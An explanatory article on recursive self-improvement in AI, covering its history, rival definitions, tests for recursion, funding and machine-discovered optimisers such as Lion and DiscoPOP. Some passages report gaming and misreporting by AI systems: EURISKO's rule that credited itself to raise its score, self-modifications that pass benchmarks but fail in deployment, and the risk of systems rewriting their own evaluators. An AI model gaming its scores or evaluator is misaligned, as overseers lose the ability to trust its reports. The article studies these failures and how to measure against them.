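# Recursive self-improvement: AI-written optimisers, self-rewriting agents and how to measure progress

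## Background: the idea and the parts of an AI system that can be improved

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the gains make later improvement easier. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, decades before any machine could attempt it. It became a practical research topic once AI systems could write working software, because AI systems are largely software. In 2026 three start-ups pursuing some version of it raised about $2 billion between them, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is working towards an automated AI researcher by a fixed date. People use the term loosely, with some applying it to any contribution by AI to AI development and others only to a loop that speeds itself up.

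### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the idea its classic form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Some quotations omit this condition, but a book excerpt on Bookmate includes it.

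*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) notes that Turing already expected in 1951 that thinking machines would "outstrip our feeble powers" before long, and dates Good's first version of the idea to 1959. Good added a specific mechanism, in which machines design machines.

Machine design is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks would also be better at designing machines. This follows almost directly from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, but the definition doesn't determine how large or fast the improvements would be. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, cost ten times as much to build, or need years of experiments that no amount of intelligence can skip. Machines would then keep improving without an "explosion". Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is more than his definition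 supports. He also thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century.

The argument also starts from an extreme case, a machine that is better than everyone at everything. The research group Epoch AI writes in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) that an intelligence explosion could arguably start well before AI research is fully automated, because AI would already be giving researchers substantial help. Since feedback could begin with a system that is useful for only some of the work, it helps to know what the work consists of.

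### Early attempts

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, the best-known early program of this kind. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could write new ones. Lenat (1983) described results in eight domains, from designing naval fleets to discovering heuristics that help to discover heuristics. According to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, fleets that EURISKO designed won the national championship of a space wargame in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

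The same overview describes a failure that has since become familiar to researchers as reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. EURISKO stored its concepts as boxes with labelled slots, as the journalist George Johnson explained for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, and it kept a score of how useful each rule had been. One rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something, and its score climbed almost to the maximum. Lenat and John Seely Brown also admitted, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, that the recursive part, learning new heuristics by discovery, had proved much harder than they first thought.

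Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, to genetic programming itself, so that the search would evolve better ways to search, with further levels above that. In the abstract, preserved in Langdon's bibliography of the field, Schmidhuber argued that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning.

### How developers build a model, and what an AI system could change

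Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading models are neural networks. Such a model combines a fixed plan of arithmetic operations, called the architecture, with billions or trillions of numbers, called the weights, which determine what it outputs. Developers set up a process that produces the weights rather than writing them by hand, and most of that process consists of text and code that an AI system could also write.

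The first part that can be improved is the training data, a very large collection of text and code, often with images and other material, which developers gather, filter and mix. An AI system can grade documents, discard poor ones, or write new training examples, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and put 340 of them in a category where a model generates data, rewards or other signals for its own training. The gains persist in the model's weights, but the quality of the signal limits how large they can be, so a model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones can learn little from itself.

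Training then adjusts the weights. The model predicts the next piece of text, a loss function turns its error into a single number, and the optimiser changes the weights to bring that number down. The optimiser's formula for one step is its update rule. In the simplest case it reads

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ is a weight at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient (how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases) and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The optimisers in actual use add refinements, such as a running average of earlier gradients. An AI system could propose a new update rule, a different schedule for the learning rate, another loss function or another architecture. The Tokyo company Sakana AI gives an example in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*. Its system ShinkaEvolve searches by program evolution: it varies programs, scores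 them and builds on the better ones. It came up with a new loss function for mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only a few of their sub-networks; the function helps to spread the load among them. A find of this sort is a few lines long, and every later training run can use it.

The training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips fail, the loss can jump for no obvious reason, and someone has to notice and fix the problem. An AI system could monitor the run. It could also write faster kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations on a chip. A faster kernel doesn't change the model's design, but it reduces the chip time each experiment needs, which indirectly helps in finding better designs.

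The long first training run, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns that model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it further on example answers and on people's choices between pairs of answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. AI systems can write the example answers, choose between the pairs and assign the rewards. They can also invent the training method. In a 2024 project by Sakana AI with Oxford and Cambridge, a language model wrote DiscoPOP, an algorithm for training models on choices between pairs of answers. The division into pre-training and post-training is a simplification. Epoch AI avoided using it to sort research tasks, partly because jobs such as writing experiment code occur in every stage.

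A finished model needs a harness before it can act. The harness is the code around the model (prompts, tools, memory, search procedure) that turns it into an agent, a system that observes, acts and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Some authors call it a "scaffold". Chen and colleagues call changes to the harness the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, since the code is open to inspection and the agent can edit it like any other file. The harness also takes the least time and compute to experiment on, because a new prompt or tool takes effect at once, with no training run.

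Each proposed change is kept or rejected by an evaluator, which can be a proof, a test, a benchmark score, or a human or another model acting as judge. AI systems can write tests and grade answers, so evaluation can also be automated, and the EURISKO story matters most here. "Better" means better according to some evaluator. If a system can influence its own evaluator, its score may rise because the system improved or because the evaluator became more lenient, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. One safeguard is a held-out score, measured on tasks or data that the system could not see.

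These parts differ in how long a change lasts. When a model revises a draft, the benefit ends with the task. Changes to the harness accumulate for as long as someone keeps the files. New weights last as long as the model is in use, while a better optimiser or data pipeline can also be used to train successors to the model that found it. RSI requires changes that persist into the next round of improvement, which excludes much of what authors call "self-refinement".

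Some of the work of improving an AI system belongs to no single part of it. Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how agents are changing its research, describes a similar sequence in which people devise an improvement, write evaluations and test infrastructure, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. AI R&D automation, the handing over of this work to AI systems, can therefore advance far in code and experiments while people still choose what to work on.

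### A funded research programme

Research on these loops grew rapidly between 2024 and 2026. In the core of their sample, Chen and colleagues counted fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Their search favoured recent, busy topics, so the exact growth rate is unreliable, but the rise is too steep for this bias to explain. In nearly all of the work, systems improve against a fixed evaluator and people audit the results.

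In April 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop dedicated to RSI in Rio de Janeiro. Schmidhuber was among the organisers, and Tencent and Meta sponsored it. The official abstract (ICLR, 2026) groups contributions under five "lenses": what changes inside the system, when it changes, what mechanism drives the change, where the system operates, and what evidence there is of improvement. The workshop's own site (ICLR, 2026) has six, because it lists alignment, security and safety separately. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists 110 papers.

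According to the site's slogan, participants should design the loops and prove the gains, which is a fair definition of the research agenda. The loops to build include a model that writes training data for its successor, an agent that edits its own harness, and a team of agents that runs experiments on optimisers. Proving the gains means measuring whether a change still helps on held-out tasks, whether the improved system is any better at making the next improvement, and how much of the work people still do. Epoch AI's task list measures the last of these by rating each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, which it calls subjective. Work on measurement is behind work on the loops. Chen and colleagues found no area of the field less developed than measurement good enough for governance to rely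 on.

Sakana AI set up an RSI Lab in Tokyo in 2026. It plans to start with models built for agents, move on to automated science, and finally build agents that write, benchmark and verify the code of their own underlying models. Sakana wants methods that need few trials, so that countries without the largest computing clusters can use them. The company also acknowledges failures in its earlier systems, including "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment".

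Start-ups have drawn more money. Recursive Superintelligence came out of stealth on May 13, 2026 with over $650 million in funding, a valuation of $4.65 billion and fewer than 30 staff (Tech.eu, *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*, 2026). Its founders include Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel of University College London. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that its first goal is a model that can improve its own code base, with experiments on the harness as well. In a July statement that Amazon (2026) published along with a $410 million cloud-computing agreement, Socher justified the company's approach by saying that "AI is code, and AI can code." This argument leaves out chips and the time that experiments take, which the size of the cloud contract suggests matter a great deal. Another co-founder, Jeff Clune, writes in *Why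 I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he lost sleep over the decision to do this work.

Two more companies followed. Two former Anthropic researchers founded Mirendil to sell self-improving AI research to outside customers (Dina, 2026, *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI*). In December, Discovery Loop, whose chief executive is Jeff Dean, closed a $1.2 billion seed round for AI aimed at hard problems in machine learning, science and engineering. The company says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops since August, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). The number of loops does not show whether later loops achieve more than earlier ones.

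OpenAI has the most explicit timetable. In an October 2025 livestream, chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki set targets of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, 2025). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in a post that by its own measurements it had reached the intern goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for a good deal of human help, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same post that agents still need significant steering on harder tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that the 2028 system would also set its own research questions, though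 according to OpenAI's post it would still work under human supervision.

OpenAI says that, for now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or stop. It also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, uses the term for something already happening. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Kavukcuoglu credited progress in recursive self-improvement for the lab's latest gains and faster releases in comments to the Financial Times.

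## When an improvement counts as recursive

OpenAI and Kavukcuoglu can both be right about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has arrived, because the term has no settled meaning. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, compared how people use the term and found that they agree only that RSI involves feedback, in which more capable models help to improve models. They disagree about how strong the feedback must be and how much of the work humans may still do.

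### Rival definitions

Under the loosest definition, any such feedback counts. METR attributes this definition to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the online forum LessWrong. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) also uses RSI to describe AI systems that "help train their successors". By this standard, RSI began when engineers first used a model to write part of the code that trained the next one.

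A stricter definition, which METR attributes to the researcher Nathan Lambert, requires feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A lab could hand half its research to AI and still not meet this definition if its models kept improving at the old rate.

In *When AI Builds Itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, instead reserve the term recursive self-improvement for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). They add that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable. In a newsletter the same month, Clark allowed two versions, a "maximalist" one that matches the essay and a "prosaic" one in which the labs' own productivity starts to compound.

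Full autonomy and accelerating growth can occur separately. The researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a stage called adequacy, at which machines can just about keep a sector going without any people, "painstakingly limping along". AI research at that stage would be autonomous but slow. Progress could also speed up for years while people still chose every research direction.

Whether RSI has begun depends on the definition. Any-feedback RSI is already here, but fully autonomous RSI is not. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Whitfill and Cunningham found the definitions so confusing that they stopped using RSI as a technical term and now discuss the strength of the feedback instead.

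That works for forecasting, but it doesn't help much with a particular system, such as an agent that edits its own prompts. An older definition is more useful there. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Under this definition, self-improvement is recursive when it expands the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. LessWrong's *recursive self improvement* entry gives the same definition, which is stricter than METR's grouping suggests. The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation that runs the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, similarly requires the improved version to make further improvements.

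This definition excludes much useful AI assistance, but it allows human participation and slow progress. If an improver becomes twice as good while the remaining problems become four times as hard, progress slows down. LessWrong's entry therefore overstates the effect when it adds that each step will yield exponentially more than the last.

### A test in four questions

Four questions turn the capacity definition into a test:

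1. Does the change persist after the task ends?
2. Does it alter the system, or only something the system produced?
3. Does it reach the process that makes changes?
4. Does the next round of improvement go better because of it?

A change counts as recursive if all four answers are yes. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, provide a notation that makes the questions more exact. They write one round of improvement as

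$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\, F_k)$$

where $X_k$ is whatever the round changes, $F_k$ is the feedback, and $I_k$ is the improver, their name for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. $X_k$ can be an answer, the model's weights, the harness, the tasks the agent practises on, or the improver itself.

For the same change, the answer to one of the first two questions can be yes and the other no. For example, a program that an agent has debugged may stay in use for years, yet the agent starts its next task unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore count a saved result as lasting improvement of the agent only if the revision also changes something reusable, such as the weights or the harness.

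For ordinary training, the answer is yes to the first two questions and no to the third. The optimiser changes the weights many times and the model improves, but the update rule stays the same throughout. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats the third question, whether a retained change affects how the system produces its next improvement, as the defining one.

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, point out, an improver that a system can edit is not necessarily a more effective one. Rising scores don't settle the matter, because a fixed improver can raise a score round after round. Shrinking gains don't settle it either, since a better improver may simply have run out of easy finds. The comparison has to give the old and new improvers the same starting point and the same resources:

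$$G(I_{k+1}, S, b) > G(I_k, S, b)$$

Here $G(I, S, b)$ is the gain on held-out tasks when improver $I$ works on starting system $S$ with budget $b$. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this comparison a swap test, and an ignition test applies the same idea to agents that improve agents. Of the 26 studies in their sample that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 ran a swap test, comparing an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points with the same budget.

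Passing the swap test once shows that the improver got better. Showing that the gains compound requires repeated swap tests in which the improver's advantage keeps growing, after accounting for all the resources used.

A test for recursion must also check that the earlier system caused the improvement, since people may have done the decisive work between rounds. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets two conditions. Varying some part of the earlier system must change how the successor comes about, which shows that the earlier system contributed. The successor must then achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer, or a greater one with the same resources. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots, proposes a control in which the improver stays fixed while everything else improves. If the full system does no better than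 this control, revising the improver contributed nothing.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Persists? | Alters the system? | Reaches the process? | Next round better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Quicker, but with no new ideas |
| Extra thinking time on one answer | No | No | No | No |
| An AI-found kernel that speeds up its own model's training | Yes | Yes, the training code | Yes, if the process includes running experiments | Slightly, per chip-hour |
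| An agent that edits its own tools | Yes | Yes | Only if it uses those tools to edit itself | Unknown without a swap test |
| The matrix multiplication proof | Yes | No | No | No known effect |

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile itself. Suppose they add an optimisation that makes compiled programs faster. The old compiler translates the new source code, which produces a compiler that can apply the optimisation but was compiled without it. That compiler then translates its own source code and produces a faster version of itself. A third pass produces an exact copy of the second result, and developers of the GNU compiler use this as a check for errors. This process is recursive in the plainest sense, but the improvement stops after one step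 because the programmers have to devise the next optimisation, and the process hasn't made them any better at doing so.

Extra thinking time is the easiest case to judge, and on its own it doesn't count as recursive. A model may reconsider its answer, run a test and fix a mistake, but the next task still starts with the same agent, as the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* on Phil Schmid's website points out. Extra thinking time can count if developers keep the results. In STaR, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning, a filter selects among the attempts, and developers train the model on the selected ones. Thinking time then produces training data, and a model that reasons better may write better data for the next round.

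Sources disagree on whether a faster kernel counts as recursive improvement. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, cite AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-evolution system, as an example of AI discoveries that feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) argues that such work makes training more efficient but leaves the efficiency of the research process unchanged. The disagreement may come from how the budget $b$ in the swap test is measured. A faster kernel makes no difference to the outcome if $b$ is a number of experiments, but if $b$ is a number of chip-hours, the kernel allows more experiments and the next round goes slightly better. Chip-hours seem the better unit, since they are what a lab runs short of. Even so, the effect can be small. If a kernel takes up a tenth of a training run and the new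 version needs a fifth less time, the run gets 2% shorter.

When an agent edits one of its own tools, whether the improvement counts as recursive depends on how the agent uses the tool. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) draws the boundary between learner and improver by use, so the same component can fall on either side. A better file-search tool makes the agent a better programmer if it uses the tool only on customers' software, but the change also improves the improver if the agent uses the tool to find and fix faults in its own code. The design of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions, is based on this overlap between coding skill and skill at self-modification.

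In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that multiplying two very large $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ operations, and that no method can do fundamentally better. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplication, so this looks like an AI system speeding up its own production.

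But an exponent only describes what happens as matrices grow without limit, and it ignores constant factors. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, $n^3$ is 1,000 times $n^{2.25}$, so the new method is slower at that size if its constant factor is more than 1,000 times that of the schoolbook method. Earlier record-holding methods had such large constant factors that nobody uses them. The lower bound, which shows that no method can beat 9/4, cannot speed up a computation. The proof is a major result by an AI system, but it becomes part of a recursive loop only if someone gets a usable program out of it, or if producing it made the system better at research.

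### Axes and levels

Several groups have tried to classify the whole field. Chen and colleagues use two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), what it learns through training (340), its evaluator (318) or the research process itself (139). The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is how closed the loop is. In the most open loop, a person reviews each change. At the middle level, an automatic signal evaluates the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies changes with no human review.

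The axes form a grid of twelve cells. Most of the literature is in the middle row, and the closed row has few papers in any column. Chen and colleagues are most concerned about the cell in which a system rewrites its own evaluator without review, because the system's definition of "better" can then drift. They call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement". They reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard.

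The grid's makers acknowledge that a system which improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods would appear in three cells, with no sign that the improvements belong to one continuous development. Chen and colleagues mention the opposite case, "scientific amnesia", in which results improve from one research campaign to the next but no knowledge of method accumulates. Such a system could look productive for a long time and still fail the fourth question.

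In September 2026 thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, proposed five levels of recursive self-improvement. Their paper, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, presents recursive self-improvement partly as a way to contain the rising cost of developing models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels. At Level 1 an AI system carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and chooses the remedies. At Levels 3 and 4 it also takes charge of its further learning and of its adaptation once it is in use. At Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process.

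Of the 491 papers that the researchers classified, about three-quarters reached only Level 1 or Level 2, and about 29 (5.9%) reached Level 5. A paper can reach Level 5 by giving a system control over its improvement process, but sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem. People can still set objectives, protect the evaluations, grant resources and veto releases at Level 5.

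Other scales use the same labels for different things. In *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), L3 means recursive self-improvement, which a system reaches when it revises the procedure that updates it. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a revised procedure that later rounds inherit earns only L2, and L3 requires verification that the new improver is better. An agent that rewrites its update procedure to no benefit would be L3 on the first scale and L2 on the second. The second scale is closer to the four questions, and a system can't earn its top label just by having permission to edit itself.

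Definitions also differ over the evaluator. Chen and colleagues would call an agent bounded if it rewrites its own improvement procedure but answers to a fixed outside benchmark. Liu and colleagues, who define RSI by changes to the improver, could count it as recursive. Schmid also wants the standard to rise, so that later rounds face a harder test, but insists that the test stay independent of the agent. A fixed benchmark stops being informative once a system scores near the top, so a long-running loop will need new tests. Without them the loop will probably stall, but the earlier rounds would be no less recursive.

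A single ladder may not work. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats how long changes last, what the system may modify and how closed the loop is as separate dimensions, and finds that existing systems combine them in different ways, with no fixed progression. One agent could redesign its whole improvement procedure while a person approves every change, and another could run unsupervised for months while adjusting only its prompts. A ladder has to rank one above the other, and the right order depends on whether the reader cares more about capability or oversight. Company safety thresholds don't depend directly on capability or oversight. The Rundown AI reports that one indicator for OpenAI's highest threshold is that improvements across generations of models take a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024.

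### Whether there is a "self"

All these schemes assume that something is improving itself, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) asks what that "self" is. AI agents run as many instances of the same trained model, and what the system seems able to do depends on where one draws its boundary. Every improvement loop also needs a signal to replace human judgement on some specific task. Something has to generate that signal and change it when it stops being useful, and Salvaggio doubts that a model can do this equally well for every part of itself. A fully enclosed loop of near-identical agents might repeat and distort what it already contains, like a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. Salvaggio points to an experiment in which agents managed the engineering for unpublished research questions but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly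 failed.

One reply is that RSI does not require a single self. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good's argument as a claim about feedback in technological development, which can run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing equipment. On this reading, a lineage is enough. Model A helps to build model B, and B is better at building models than A was, whether or not B is "the same" system. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls this "easy" RSI, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop other, better AI. In "hard" RSI, a system redesigns itself while keeping the same memories and goals. Salvaggio's question about identity is a serious problem for the hard version but barely affects the easy one.

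*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that recursive self-improvement fundamentally depends on self-reference. Its strictest example is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such a program does need to reason about itself, but a model that designs a successor instead needs to know how models work, which it could learn by studying another company's system.

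However, engineers have long used machine tools to make more accurate machine tools, and computers to design faster computers. If a lineage may include the engineers, the lineage reply makes these recursive improvement too, and the term no longer identifies anything new about AI. Salvaggio's point about boundaries therefore still holds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts this point by requiring any claim of autonomous RSI to specify how much people are involved and where. For a lineage of models, that means stating who chose the research problem, who supplied the test and who decided which successor to keep.

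## Optimisation algorithms found by machines

If a machine found a better optimiser, all later training runs could be cheaper. Researchers have been using machines to search for one for about ten years, long enough for others to test the best-known results against properly tuned optimisers.

### What an optimiser does

Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, moves each weight against its gradient $g_t$. Other optimisers use the gradient to compute a different update $u_t$, so the general rule is

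$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, u_t$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate again. Plain gradient descent, where $u_t = g_t$, works badly when gradients differ greatly in size, because a weight with gradients around 10 takes steps ten thousand times larger than a weight with gradients around 0.001. No single learning rate suits both.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, deals with this by keeping two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

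$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

$$u_t = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays constant, the momentum $m_t$ settles at that gradient and $\sqrt{v_t}$ at its absolute value, so the update is close to 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, $m_t$ stays near zero and the weight hardly moves.

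AdamW, the long-standing default for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This is called weight decay, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Researchers must choose $\eta$, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\lambda$, which are called hyperparameters, before training starts. Many claims about new optimisers depend on how well the researchers chose these settings for the old optimiser.

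### Learned networks and readable formulas

One approach replaces the formula for $u_t$ with a neural network. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used a small network that took a weight's gradient and returned an update. They trained this network to lower the loss of the models it updated. Google's VeLO (2022) used the same idea with about 4,000 TPU-months of training (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and it needs no hand-set learning rate. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) objects that learned optimisers are usually trained on a limited number of small tasks and struggle with much larger models and longer runs.

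The alternative is to search for a formula that people can read. *Neural Optimizer Search* (2017) trained a controller network to assemble update rules from a fixed list of inputs and operations. One rule it found, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by $e$ when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and divides it by $e$ when they don't. The list included ready-made running averages, so the search could not change how they were computed. AutoML-Zero (2020) removed this restriction and evolved entire learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, but only on toy tasks.

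*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) points out that a readable rule is easier to analyse and to compare with hand-designed ones. But a rule found on small models may still fail on large ones.

### How a program search produced Lion

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Google, applied AutoML-Zero's kind of search to the optimiser alone. Each candidate was a short program that received a weight, its gradient, the learning rate and two memory variables, and returned an update. Every line applied one of 45 mathematical functions.

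The search started from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. In each cycle it drew two programs at random, copied the better one, changed the copy, added it to the population and deleted the oldest program. A change could insert a line, delete a line or alter one of a line's inputs. Evolution was necessary because good programs are rare. The best of more than two million random programs was still much worse than AdamW.

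Testing a program meant training a small model with it, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU. Many programs did the same computation as an earlier one in different code. The software detected these duplicates and reused the old scores, so only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in each search had to run. The whole effort used about 3,000 TPU-days.

The intended training runs were over 10,000 times larger than these tests. Some programs kept improving on the small task while getting worse on one about 500 times larger. This began early in half of the 50 searches. The researchers therefore added a series of larger tests. A program had to beat the baseline on a task 10 times the original size before they tried it on one 100 times the original size.

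The winning program contained a lot of clutter. After software had removed the lines with no effect, its core, with rounded constants, was

$$c_t = 0.1\, g_t + 0.9\, v_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = -0.1\, g_t + 1.1\, c_t, \qquad u_t = \frac{c_t}{\sqrt{c_t^2}}$$

The researchers simplified the rest by hand. They deleted an arcsine and a clipping step after checking that results did not suffer, and a hyperbolic cosine whose output was never used. Dividing a number by its own absolute value leaves only its sign. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $v_t = 0.01\, g_t + 0.99\, v_{t-1}$, an ordinary running average. This leaves Lion, short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum":

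$$u_t = \operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t\big)$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda w_t), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

Suppose $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the momentum is 0.2 and the gradient is −3, with no weight decay. The mix inside the sign function is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-3) = -0.12$. Its sign is negative, so the weight moves up by exactly one learning rate. A gradient of −300 would have moved it the same distance. The new momentum is $0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.01 \times (-3) = 0.168$, so one gradient of the opposite sign has lowered the long-term average only slightly and left it positive. The weight will move up again at the next step only if the next gradient is below −1.512.

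Lion stores one number per weight, compared with two for AdamW. One image model needed at least 16 TPUs with AdamW but 8 with Lion, and its ImageNet test accuracy rose from 75.48% to 77.44%. On one language dataset, Lion trained a 731-million-parameter model about twice as fast as AdamW. The advantage was smaller in a 7.5-billion-parameter model, where Lion scored 24.7 on text-generation tasks against 24.1 for Adafactor, another memory-saving optimiser. Google has used Lion in its search advertising model.

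A later evolutionary search also arrived at sign-based updates, according to *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), although its test runs lasted only 500 steps.

### Machine-found learning objectives

A machine can also search for the loss function that an optimiser reduces. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and Holt (2024) used such a search to find DiscoPOP, an algorithm for learning from choices between pairs of answers. They showed a language model earlier loss functions and their scores, asked it to write a new one in code, tested the result and repeated the process. This method is similar to, but simpler than, the evolutionary searches that language models now run on many kinds of program.

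Let $\rho$ measure how much more the model in training favours the preferred answer than the original model did. The standard loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, which always falls as $\rho$ rises. DiscoPOP blends it with an exponential:

$$L(\rho) = \big(1-\sigma(\rho)\big)\log\!\big(1+e^{-\beta\rho}\big) + \sigma(\rho)\, e^{-\beta\rho}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the loss is about 0.79 at $\rho = -2.4$, 0.88 at $\rho = 1.4$ and 0.61 at $\rho = 10$. So in a narrow band around zero, the loss rises as the model improves, and training pushes the model slightly the wrong way. A person would be unlikely to design a loss like this, but Lu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results that carried over to held-out tasks.

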